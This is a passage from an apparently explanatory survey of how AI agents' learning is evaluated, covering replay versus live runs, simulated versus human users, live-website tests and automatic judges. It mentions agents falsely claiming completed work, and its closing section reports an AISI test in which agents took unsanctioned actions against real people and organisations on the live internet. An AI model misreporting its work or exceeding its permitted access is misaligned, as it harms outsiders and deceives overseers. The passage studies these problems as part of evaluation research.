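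Neither run shows how much the agents learned from earlier tasks. *Continual Learning Exam* points out that measuring this would require a matched run that resets the agent's saved knowledge before every task. The low pass rates on final assignments are not evidence of poor learning, because an agent that fails one assignment fails all the later ones. In the second run, Opus 5 passed 85.8% of first assignments and 23.3% of fifth assignments, but it passed 70% of the fifth assignments it unlocked. The 70% figure is also biased, because the agent unlocked fifth assignments only in tasks that suited it.

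All agents also took the 120 tasks in one fixed order. If the later tasks were easier, an agent that learned nothing would seem to improve. Repeating the test with the tasks shuffled would separate the effect of a task's position from that of its difficulty, although assignments that build on each other must keep their order.

### The same test after different experience

An evaluator can keep the last task the same and vary what comes before it, which avoids comparing early tasks with late ones. AhaBench does this with puzzles in which the agent questions a partner who knows the hidden explanation of a strange story. The agent works through seven stories, with fewer hints each time and none for the last. After each story it sees the solution, a model dialogue, its own guess and its score. The evaluator compares the agent's score on the seventh story with the score from a separate attempt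 by the same model that has not seen the other six. The stories are run in seven orders so that each comes last once.

Qwen 3.6 Plus scored about 86 out of 100 on the first story and 37 on the last, because the hints had disappeared. Without the earlier stories, it scored 24.5 on the same final stories, so experience raised its score by 12.6 points (95% interval 7.4 to 20.0). The intervals for the other four models included zero. But with only seven stories, the test can reliably detect only differences of at least 10 to 15 points for most models, so it could easily have missed smaller benefits.

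Another part of AhaBench varies how much the agent is taught. The agent attempts a mathematical computation, receives either the answer alone or the answer with an explanation and working code, and then tries the same kind of problem with new inputs. Qwen 3.6 Plus solved 94% of the new problems after receiving the explanation and code, and 6% after receiving only the answer. The agent can adapt the code it was given, so a high score may show skill in reusing code more than in working out a method.

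Cheng and colleagues also report that GPT-5.4 learned something from the answer alone, citing a rise in its accuracy from 56.5% to 73.9%. This comparison includes only the 23 problems, out of 50, that it finished under all three conditions. In the full results, it finished 37 problems without teaching and 23 after seeing an answer, but solved 17 in each case, so its success rate over all 50 problems was 34% with or without the answer. Leaving out unfinished attempts can make an agent appear to have learned when it has only finished fewer tasks.

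### Learning from a verdict or a correction

The evaluator can also keep the tasks the same and vary the feedback. In *Learning on the Job*, Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026) gave agents 97 banking tasks from τ-bench, a benchmark of customer-service conversations, with a language model playing the customer. Each agent attempted every task once in each of four rounds. After every conversation, one version of the agent was told only whether the final bank records were correct. Another also received the correct sequence of actions whenever it failed. The baseline could search the same roughly 700 policy documents but remembered nothing between conversations.

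With Mistral Large, average success over the four rounds was 6.4% for the baseline, 10.3% with verdicts and 17.0% with corrections. In the first round, each of the three versions solved between five and nine tasks. By the fourth, the version with verdicts solved 14 and the version with corrections solved 23. Claude Sonnet 5 went from 26 to 48 tasks with corrections.

The agent with verdicts learned less but was more consistent. When it solved a task, it solved the same task in the next round 88% of the time, compared with 65% for the agent with corrections. This may be because most of the tasks it solved were ones the baseline could also solve.

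τ-bench's strictest score counts a task only if the agent solves it in all four rounds, and by that measure all three versions scored 3.1%. The score is unsuitable for a learner, because a task that the agent fails in the first round and then masters can never count.

Since every task is repeated three times, the memory might only store answers. Tablan and colleagues reply that it stores general rules for what to do in a given situation, that the customer's wording changes each time, and that another model could use the saved rules. The last point doesn't rule out stored answers, because they would also have helped the second model, which attempted the same 97 tasks.

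The first round of their experiment is a better test of transfer to new tasks. The memory already held lessons from earlier tasks when the agent reached later ones, yet the agent's success stayed close to the baseline's. The experiment therefore shows learning on repeated tasks, which are common in customer service, but no measurable transfer. The researchers suggest that each task depends on its own rule. They work for the company that makes the memory system they tested, and they ran each condition only once.

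### Why on-policy runs need more repetitions

A single run is weak evidence because small differences early in a sequence can grow. If a learner happens to solve the first task, it may save a useful rule, which changes how it handles the second task and what feedback it gets. Two runs of the same agent can therefore end with different memories. In replay, every run receives the same history, which removes this source of variation.

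Let S be the final score and H the history that the agent learned from. Then

Var(S) = E[Var(S | H)] + Var(E[S | H])

The first term is the variation that remains when the history is fixed, and the second is the variation between histories. Suppose their standard deviations are 2 and 6 points. To compare two agents with a standard error of 2 points, an evaluator needs two runs of each agent in replay and 20 of each on-policy. However, the replay result applies only to the recorded history. To generalise to other histories, the evaluator needs several recordings, but can use the same ones for every agent.

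Runs of the same model can diverge widely in AhaBench's vending business. In five one-year runs without special incidents, Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro went bankrupt twice, losing $500 each time, and recovered in the other three. Its average profit across all five runs was $495, while the three runs in which it recovered had an average result of about $1,160.

In a harder version, with refunds, machine faults and fraudulent messages, Claude Opus 4.6 earned $2,834 on average and GLM 5.1 earned $2,884. The 95% intervals imply standard deviations between runs of about $1,600 for Claude Opus 4.6 and $360 for GLM 5.1. An evaluator would need about 160 runs of each agent to have an 80% chance of detecting a $500 difference between two agents as variable as Claude Opus 4.6, but only nine of each if both were as consistent as GLM 5.1. A single pass through all of AhaBench costs about $50,000 in model fees,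 so few teams could afford 160 runs of each agent.

The vending results also don't separate learning from wealth. The agent sees at most eight summaries of recent events, and its past affects it mostly through the stock and cash it has accumulated. Earnings may rise because the machine is better stocked, even if the agent's decisions are no better than before. Cheng and colleagues suggest saving the state of the business at one moment and continuing from there with two copies of the agent, giving only one of them a rule drawn from earlier experience.

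### How much each benchmark responds to the agent

All of these benchmarks let the agent act, but they differ in how much of its later experience depends on its actions. AhaBench appears three times in the table because its parts differ so much.

| Benchmark | Does the next task depend on the agent? | Does feedback depend on it? | Do changes to the surroundings carry over? | Place between replay and online |
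|---|---|---|---|---|
| AhaBench, computations | No | No, the lesson is the same whatever the agent answered | No | Lesson close to replay, followed by an online test |
| AhaBench, puzzles | No | Partly: the partner answers its questions, but the solution and model dialogue are fixed | No | Online, with largely fixed lessons |
| Learning on the Job | No | The verdict does; the correct actions are fixed | No, only the memory does | Online, with partly fixed lessons |
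| MetaClaw-Bench | No | Yes, it concerns the agent's previous answer | Yes, within a workday | Online |
| Continual Learning Exam | Yes, a pass unlocks the next assignment | Yes | Yes, within a task | Online |
| AhaBench, vending business | Yes, each day follows from earlier decisions | Yes | Yes, for the whole year | Fully online, in simulation |

A test is more realistic when its environment responds more to what the agent does, but its results are harder to explain. In the Continual Learning Exam, a strong agent unlocks more assignments, which gives it more experience to learn from. Two agents with equally good memories could therefore learn different amounts because one was better at the work from the start. The fixed lessons in AhaBench's computations prevent this, but they can't test whether an agent would have found anything worth learning on its own.

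### Access to a history and learning from it

Many memory tests give every agent the same long history and ask questions about it. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) argues that these tests measure access to the past, whereas learning requires experience to improve later actions, and it distinguishes four conditions for this. For example, a travel assistant must keep the note that its user never flies before nine, find it when booking, take it into account, and make a better booking as a result. A question such as "When does this user like to fly?" mainly tests the first two conditions.

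The paper proposes comparing an agent that keeps its memory with a copy whose memory has been reset. The evaluator measures the difference in success immediately after a lesson and again after the agent has worked on other tasks. If the difference is 20 points at first and 5 points later, the agent has retained a quarter of the gain. A stored note can stop helping because newer notes may rank above it in a search.

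A defender of replay could argue that it isolates the memory component. If every agent reads the same record, none can score higher because it had easier customers or luckier early results. The evaluator can also follow the record with new tasks instead of recall questions and measure whether the agent acts better, which answers much of the paper's objection.

AhaBench offers a protocol of this kind for comparing memory methods. A new method learns from recordings of an agent with the same base model working on the first six puzzles, and runs live only on the seventh. This requires 84 new episodes instead of 672. It loses relatively little because the solutions and model dialogues would have been the same in a live run. However, the protocol can't measure whether better notes after the second puzzle would have led to better questions in the third.

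Learning on the Job provides some support for the defender. Mistral Large solved 28.9% of tasks with a frozen memory built by Claude Sonnet 5, compared with an average of 17.0% while building its own memory from corrections. The frozen memory had the advantage of being complete from the start, but Mistral Large still solved only 23.7% in the final round, when its own memory was nearly complete. Another agent's experience was therefore at least as useful as its own, probably because Claude Sonnet 5, the stronger model, had solved many more tasks.

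However, a shared history isolates the effect of memory only for that history. Suppose agent A scores 60% after its own experience and agent B scores 45% after its own, but B scores 55% when it learns from A's history. Of A's 15-point lead, 5 points come from using the same history better and 10 from having gathered a better one. If A scores only 44% after learning from B's history, the memory comparison reverses on that history, with B ahead by one point. An evaluator who used only one of the two histories would have reported a clear winner. AMemGym's changes in rank between conversation sources suggest the same risk, though these changes are uncertain.

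Testing both agents on both histories takes four sets of runs instead of two. The two extra sets can reuse recordings from the on-policy runs, so the evaluator only has to run the learning and the final test. The results show how much of an agent's lead depends on how it uses its experience and how much on which experience it gets.

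## Simulated users and live services

The case for letting an agent gather its own experience depends on the test responding much as the real world would. In AMemGym, MemoryBench and τ-bench, a language model plays the user, and it may be more patient and better informed than a real user. Since 2025, several research groups have checked for such differences by having people play the user.

### How a simulated user works

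A simulated user follows a policy too. Dou, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *SimulatorArena*, a benchmark for such simulators, write the user's message at turn t as

yᵤ,ₜ ~ πᵤ(· | Iᵤ, Sᵤ, Hₜ₋₁)

where Iᵤ is what the user knows and wants, Sᵤ is the user's way of writing, and Hₜ₋₁ is the conversation so far. The assistant sees the conversation but not Iᵤ or Sᵤ. It has to find out what the user wants by asking, or by proposing something and reading the reaction.

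For the traveller to Lisbon, the simulator's instructions would contain a hidden goal of booking a Thursday flight that leaves after nine. They would also describe a persona, perhaps someone who writes short, impatient messages. Under the feedback rules, the simulator might mention the nine o'clock limit only after the assistant has proposed an earlier flight, and end the conversation when it has a booking or after ten messages.

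The designer must also decide whether to give the simulator the right answer, in this case the 10.15 flight. A simulator that has the answer can reliably detect a bad booking, but it may also reveal the answer to the agent, as MemoryBench's simulator could. Without the answer, a simulator may approve a booking that a real traveller would reject. Withholding the answer doesn't always help, because a strong language model can often work it out.

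### People and simulators on the same tasks

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play the customer in 165 τ-bench tasks, with three conversations per task. They then ran 31 simulators on the same tasks with the same agent, GPT-5.2. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of its conversations with people. It succeeded more often with most of the general-purpose simulators, reaching 77.8% with the most favourable one.

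The table compares the people's messages with those of one simulator, GPT-4o.

| Share of the customer's messages that | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| have three words or fewer | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| contain a polite phrase | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| express uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| switch to another request or approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

In one task, the customer wants to return an air purifier. When the agent asked for identification, GPT-4o, playing the customer, gave a name and postcode in a full sentence, added that it did not remember the order number, and finished in three turns. The person playing the same role typed only a name and postcode, had to correct them after an error, could not identify the order, and needed eight turns.

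Even the 63.6% success rate may be higher than an agent would achieve with ordinary customers. Zhou and colleagues used a language model to check how well participants had played their parts and kept only the conversations that passed, but an agent in a real shop would also have to serve inattentive customers. Four simulators trained specifically to behave like users gave success rates below the human figure, but the researchers attribute this to the simulators' difficulty in following the task instructions.

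*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o as the agent with different simulated users. Replacing Claude Sonnet 3.7 with Sonnet 4.5 as the user simulator raised the agent's success rate on 115 retail tasks from 67.0% to 75.9%. Two developers who tested the same agent with different simulators could therefore report scores nearly nine percentage points apart.

The researchers also recruited roughly 340 people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. They chose 18 tasks, three at each of six levels of difficulty, based on how often the agent had succeeded in five simulated runs. With American participants, the agent succeeded in 30.8% of conversations on tasks it had never solved with the simulator, and in only 39.0% on tasks it had solved in 60% of simulated runs.

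Task selection could explain some of the first difference. If an agent solves a task 15% of the time, it has a 44% chance of failing five times in a row, so some tasks in the hardest group probably looked harder than they were. It can't explain the fall from 60% to 39%. The agent averaged about 68% with that simulator, so new simulated runs of those tasks would, if anything, have tended to give a higher figure.

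A single simulated style also hides differences between groups of users. The agent succeeded in 50.6% of conversations with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English. Among participants aged 55 and over, the figures were 52.1% and 33.4%, although the second figure comes from only 22 people. Differences between countries were not statistically significant.

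The causes of failure also differed between simulated and human users. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations of each kind. They blamed the agent alone for 48.9% of failures with simulated users and 24.5% of those with people, and the user alone for 40.0% and 62.2%, respectively. A developer who studied only simulated failures would work on how the agent executes requests, and might neglect customers who misread a question or leave something out.

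### Realistic messages and accurate scores

A simulator can write unlike a person and still predict fairly well how often an agent will succeed with people. Zhou and colleagues measured this by grouping tasks by difficulty and averaging the gaps between the agent's success rates with the simulator and with people, giving larger groups more weight. GPT-4o had the lowest calibration error of the 16 simulators in their main comparison, at 0.096, although its writing style was among the least human. Separate groups of people differed from each other by 0.081. GPT-5.1 reacted most like people when things went wrong, but its calibration error was 0.172.

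Prompting simulated users to sound more human can make the scores less accurate. The researchers told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, push back and show frustration. On 50 tasks, the share of polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the human 11%. But uncertain messages rose from 7% to 13%, compared with 6% for people, and the calibration error increased from 0.18 to 0.29. Seshadri and colleagues had more success with a prompt that limited politeness, which narrowed the gap for some of the groups that their simulator had represented worst. *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (2025) also found consistent differences between people and simulated users, so the problem is not limited to τ-bench.

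People's judgments of whether a conversation succeeded can also differ from the results of automatic checks. τ-bench checks whether the final database matches the expected one. Participants in Zhou and colleagues' study considered the task a success in 70.6% of the conversations that failed this check, and a failure or only a partial success in 33% of those that passed. Participants can't see the database, so they may believe an agent that only claims to have issued a refund. The check may wrongly reject an acceptable alternative. It also passes most conversations in which the agent refuses a request as company policy requires, even though the customer doesn't get what they wanted. An agent would learn different behavior depending on which of the two judgments it learned from.

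### Do simulators rank assistants as people do?

Both τ-bench studies tested only one agent with people, so they show that simulated scores can be too high but not whether they would lead a developer to choose the wrong agent. Dou and colleagues come closer to testing this, with 909 conversations between 107 people and nine assistants that tutored them in maths or helped them write a document. The people rated each conversation out of ten. GPT-4o then simulated the same users, and a language model rated the assistants.

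The researchers compared the two sets of ratings over 27 combinations, each pairing an assistant with a difficulty level or document type. With a basic simulator, the rank correlation was 0.61 for tutoring and 0.55 for writing. The correlations rose to 0.77 and 0.70 when the simulator received a detailed profile of each user, including habits such as making grammatical mistakes or avoiding mathematical notation.

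These correlations support using simulators for coarse comparisons, but they probably overstate how well a simulator would rank nine new assistants. A language model extracted each profile from the same conversation that the simulator was to reproduce, so the profile might contain clues to the rating. For example, it might describe a student as struggling because the assistant had explained the problem badly. The 27 combinations also differ in difficulty as well as in assistant, so a simulator could get some credit for recognizing which problems are hard. For writing, people rated seven of the assistants about equally and two small models lower, so a simulator can achieve a fair correlation just by separating those two from the rest.

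Human ratings are also inconsistent. When two people wrote about the same topic with the same assistant, their ratings of the conversation differed by more than one point in 41.9% of cases. Averaging over many people reduces this noise, but it is expensive. The human conversations took over 20 minutes on average and cost about $10,000 in total, or $11 each. The simulated ones cost less than 3% as much.

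### Fixed questions and conversations in ChatBench

An exam question is like a recording in that nothing the model writes can change what it reads. For *ChatBench*, Chang, Anderson and Hofman (2025) took 396 multiple-choice questions in maths, physics and moral reasoning from MMLU, a widely used set of exam questions. They had GPT-4o and the much smaller Llama-3.1-8b answer each question 50 times. They then gave the same questions to people, who could ask one of the models about them in their own words before choosing an answer. The published data contain 7,336 such conversations.

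When the models answered alone, GPT-4o's average accuracy was 25 percentage points higher than Llama's. When people used the models, the gap was nine points for those who went straight to the model and five for those who first tried the question on their own. GPT-4o was still ahead, but a developer might reasonably choose a small, cheap model that is five points behind and reject one that is 25 points behind.

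The gap shrank partly because people often asked something other than the exam question. Only 34% of conversations followed the benchmark's pattern, in which the person roughly copies the question, the model answers and the person submits that answer. In over 300 conversations, a person using GPT-4o gave a wrong answer to a question that the model had always answered correctly on its own. The model stated the correct answer in only 36% of these conversations. In the rest, the person had often left out information that the model needed. People also caught some of the models' mistakes, and Llama made more mistakes than GPT-4o.

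For individual questions, the correlation between a model's accuracy alone and the accuracy of people using it was about 0.45. If only sampling noise had lowered the correlation, it would have been between 0.88 and 0.94.

Chang and colleagues then tried to predict people's results with a simulated user, also run by GPT-4o. It received an exam question, wrote a first message to the assistant, and after each reply either wrote another message or submitted an answer. They trained one version on people's conversations about 237 of the questions. The table shows how strongly each method's accuracy correlated with people's accuracy on questions outside that training set.

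| Method | People using GPT-4o | People using Llama-3.1-8b |
|---|---|---|
| The model answers the exam question alone | 0.49 | 0.61 |
| Simulated user without training | 0.41 | 0.39 |
| Simulated user trained on people's conversations | 0.63 | 0.65 |

The untrained simulator predicted people's accuracy less well than the fixed questions did. It rarely made people's mistakes, so it overestimated how often they would succeed. An evaluator who replaces a fixed test with an unchecked simulation may therefore get a less accurate result. Training the simulator on real conversations helped, although for Llama the advantage over fixed questions was small. Those conversations came from the same two assistants whose results it predicted, so the experiment doesn't show how well it would predict results for a third.

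### Learners that adapt to the simulator

A simulator's inaccuracies matter more when the agent learns from it. Suppose a shop's assistant can find an order by asking for the order number, which works 95% of the time if the customer has the number and never otherwise. It can also search by name, which works 80% of the time for everyone. The simulated customer always has the number, but only half of real customers do. An assistant that learns from the simulator will switch from names to numbers, and its simulated success rate will rise from 80% to 95%. With real customers, its success rate would fall from 80% to 47.5%.

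A simulated user that reveals too much information inflates a fixed agent's score. A learning agent also adapts its behaviour to the simulator, so its learning curve can rise while it gets worse at its actual task. Zhou and colleagues warn that this may lead developers to optimise agents in the wrong direction. Neither they nor Seshadri and colleagues tested this effect, because their agents did not learn.

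A simulated user that is too cooperative can also deprive a learner of corrections. In an airline task from Zhou and colleagues' study, the customer wanted to change a trip from New York to Chicago, but the conversation had turned to a different reservation. The human user twice answered, "Wrong reservation". GPT-4o, simulating the user, apologised for its confusion and asked the agent to add three bags to the reservation anyway. The person would have corrected a learner, while the simulator would have told it to continue. The researchers chose this case as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often simulators accept such errors.

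### Testing on live websites

An evaluator can avoid simulated responses by sending agents to real services. *An Illusion of Progress?* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2025) introduced Online-Mind2Web, which has 300 tasks on 136 live websites. Most of the tasks come from the recorded benchmark Mind2Web. The researchers tested six agents and had at least two people judge each attempt.

A live test can overstate an agent's ability as badly as a recorded one. Two of the agents, Browser Use and OpenAI's Operator, had reported scores of nearly 90% on WebVoyager, which also uses live websites, but they achieved 30.0% and 61.3% on Online-Mind2Web. WebVoyager's tasks were easier. A simple program that ran one Google search and opened a result solved 51% of a sample of them, compared with 22% of a sample from Online-Mind2Web. WebVoyager's automatic judge also accepted many failed attempts.

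The project shows how quickly recordings go out of date. The researchers checked 650 of Mind2Web's tasks, which date from 2023, and found that 47% were no longer valid or had outdated reference trajectories. In replay, an agent can still get full marks for following a path that no longer exists on the live site. Replay scores can be compared with each other, but they measure performance on an older version of the web.

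In their live tests, Xue and colleagues left out websites with strong protection against automated visitors, so the results offer little evidence of how an agent would do on the sites most likely to block it. When a task stops working, they plan to replace it with one of similar difficulty. Otherwise, if redesigned pages made 10% of the tasks impossible, an unchanged agent that once scored 60% would score about 54%. But replacing tasks means that agents tested a year apart face different sets of tasks, so either way, only agents tested at about the same time can be compared fairly.

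Time and money limit repetition further. Operator took up to 44 minutes on difficult tasks. If each of the 74 hardest tasks took that long, running them one after another would take 54 hours. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) gives the cost of later runs on all 300 tasks, using various models with two agent programs, SeeAct and Browser Use.

| Program and model | Success rate | Total cost | Cost per task |
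|---|---|---|---|
| SeeAct with GPT-5 | 42.3% | $171 | $0.57 |
| Browser Use with Claude Sonnet 4 | 40.0% | $1,577 | $5.26 |
| SeeAct with Claude Sonnet 4 | 36.7% | $246 | $0.82 |
| Browser Use with DeepSeek V3 | 32.3% | $215 | $0.72 |

With the same model, Browser Use cost more than six times as much as SeeAct and scored 3.3 points higher, a difference smaller than the standard error of about four points for two independent runs. These results are all below Operator's 61.3%, but the leaderboard did not test Operator, so they don't show that agents got worse.

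### Who decides whether a live task succeeded

A live website has no built-in check like AndroidWorld's, and people are too slow to judge thousands of attempts. Xue and colleagues therefore built an automatic judge, WebJudge, which works in three steps:

1. A language model lists the requirements in the task, such as a restaurant's location and minimum rating.
2. It describes each screenshot, rates its relevance and keeps the important ones.
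3. It decides whether the agent met the requirements, using those screenshots and the list of actions.

WebJudge ignores the agent's closing message, because agents often claim to have done things they haven't. The table shows the success rates, in per cent, as judged by people and by WebJudge using each of two models.

| Agent | People | WebJudge (GPT-4o) | WebJudge (o4-mini) |
|---|---|---|---|
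| Operator | 61.3 | 71.8 | 58.3 |
| Claude Computer Use 3.7 | 56.3 | 59.7 | 47.3 |
| SeeAct | 30.7 | 39.8 | 30.0 |
| Browser Use | 30.0 | 40.1 | 26.0 |
| Claude Computer Use 3.5 | 29.0 | 35.8 | 24.0 |
| Agent-E | 28.0 | 34.7 | 27.0 |

Both versions put the same two agents at the top as people do, but they show Operator leading Claude Computer Use 3.7 by 11 or 12 points rather than 5. The other four agents' scores are too close on all three measures for their order to mean much.

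An automatic judge's average can also be accurate when many of its individual verdicts are wrong. For SeeAct, the o4-mini version's estimate was within a point of the human figure, yet it disagreed with people on 44 of 300 tasks (14.7%). It must have accepted about 21 failures and rejected about 23 successes, so the errors nearly cancelled out. That judge may be good enough to score a fixed agent, but it would mislead an agent that used the verdicts as feedback, because about 21 of the 90 attempts it marked as successes, almost a quarter, had failed.

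### Recorded responses with a simulated fallback

Agents also call online services directly through interfaces called APIs, and these change too. *LiveMCPBench* (2025), a benchmark of agents with many tools, notes that most tests of tool use rely on simulated APIs because real ones are unstable. *StableToolBench* (Guo, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) examined ToolBench, whose tasks required thousands of real APIs. Only 44.4% of the API calls still worked, and agents scored lower than the original paper had reported a few months earlier.

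Their compromise is a virtual server, which handles each call as follows:

1. It looks for a stored response to the same call with the same arguments.
2. If it finds none, it calls the real service.
3. If the service does not respond properly, GPT-4 writes a plausible response from the documentation and up to five recorded examples.
4. The server stores the new response, whether real or simulated, for later agents.

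This test is semi-online because the agent chooses its own calls but receives recorded data whenever someone has made the same call before. By February 2024 the store held about 165,000 responses. A second agent that makes the same call gets the same answer, which makes the test repeatable and saves the cost of the real service. Guo and colleagues report that the virtual server is comparable to the real services in realism and diversity.

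The design distorts tasks in which an agent's actions should change later responses. The server looks up stored responses by service and arguments, regardless of what the agent did earlier. Suppose an assistant lists the traveller's bookings, books a flight to Lisbon and lists the bookings again. The second list is identical to the first, so the flight is missing. An assistant that checks its work may therefore book the flight twice, while one that never checks will appear to have done well.

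Agents also get different proportions of real and invented data. Earlier agents' calls filled much of the store, so a new agent that behaves like them will mostly receive recorded responses. An agent that makes different calls will depend more on GPT-4, whose fares for one passenger may contradict its fares for two. The server saves GPT-4's responses, so a mistake in one can be passed on to every later agent that makes the same call. *StableToolBench-MirrorAPI* (2025) replaces GPT-4 with a model trained on real API responses, much like the learned world models that estimate performance from logs. This should make the invented responses more realistic, but a stored list of bookings still won't change when an agent makes a new booking.

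The fallback also removes failures that an agent would meet in use. When the real service is down, the virtual one usually supplies an answer, so the test is a poor measure of whether an agent notices an outage and tries something else. Task selection has a similar effect. Guo and colleagues kept only the 765 of 1,100 tasks that language models classified as solvable, which reduces noise but leaves out the cases where an agent should recognise that it can't help.

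Scoring still depends on a language model as judge. *Notation Matters* (2026) compared text formats for agents on this benchmark, with GPT-4 judging some models and a DeepSeek model judging the rest. The same judge scored each model in every format, so the comparison of formats is fair, but a difference in scores between two models with different judges could come from the judges.

### Side effects

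Even a well-behaved agent can affect other people in a live test. It may reserve a seat that someone else wanted or send a message that an employee has to answer. The next run also starts under different conditions, because the seat is no longer available.

In a more serious case, staff at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July 2026 during a routine cybersecurity evaluation. According to AISI (2026), agents in 10 of 122 runs had taken 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet against real people and organisations. AISI contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it. In a passage quoted by the software developer Simon Willison (2026), AISI says that the activity began on 25 July, about three days before anyone noticed, that the attempts failed, and that it knows of no real harm.

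Ten runs out of 122 is 8%, but this isn't an estimate of how often agents in ordinary use would do the same. Out-Law, a legal news service, reports that AISI had switched off some of the models' safeguards to measure their full abilities, had deliberately given them internet access, and had not explicitly told them what was off limits. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that an agent running Anthropic's Mythos 5 took most of the actions, and that AISI had not expected behaviour this severe.

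A short trial would not have reliably revealed unsanctioned actions. If each run independently has an 8% chance of one, ten runs have a 43% chance of showing none. An evaluator who sees nothing wrong in a few runs on the internet has therefore learned little about what the agent might do in a hundred.

A sealed environment would have protected the people and organisations involved, which is reason enough to use one for most tests of ability. But it leaves out the outsiders whom a live agent can affect. An evaluator could log an agent's attempts to reach an outside address and learn that it had tried to leave the test. The evaluator could not learn whether the agent would have stopped on realising that it had reached a real organisation, because the agent cannot get a response from one in a sealed environment.
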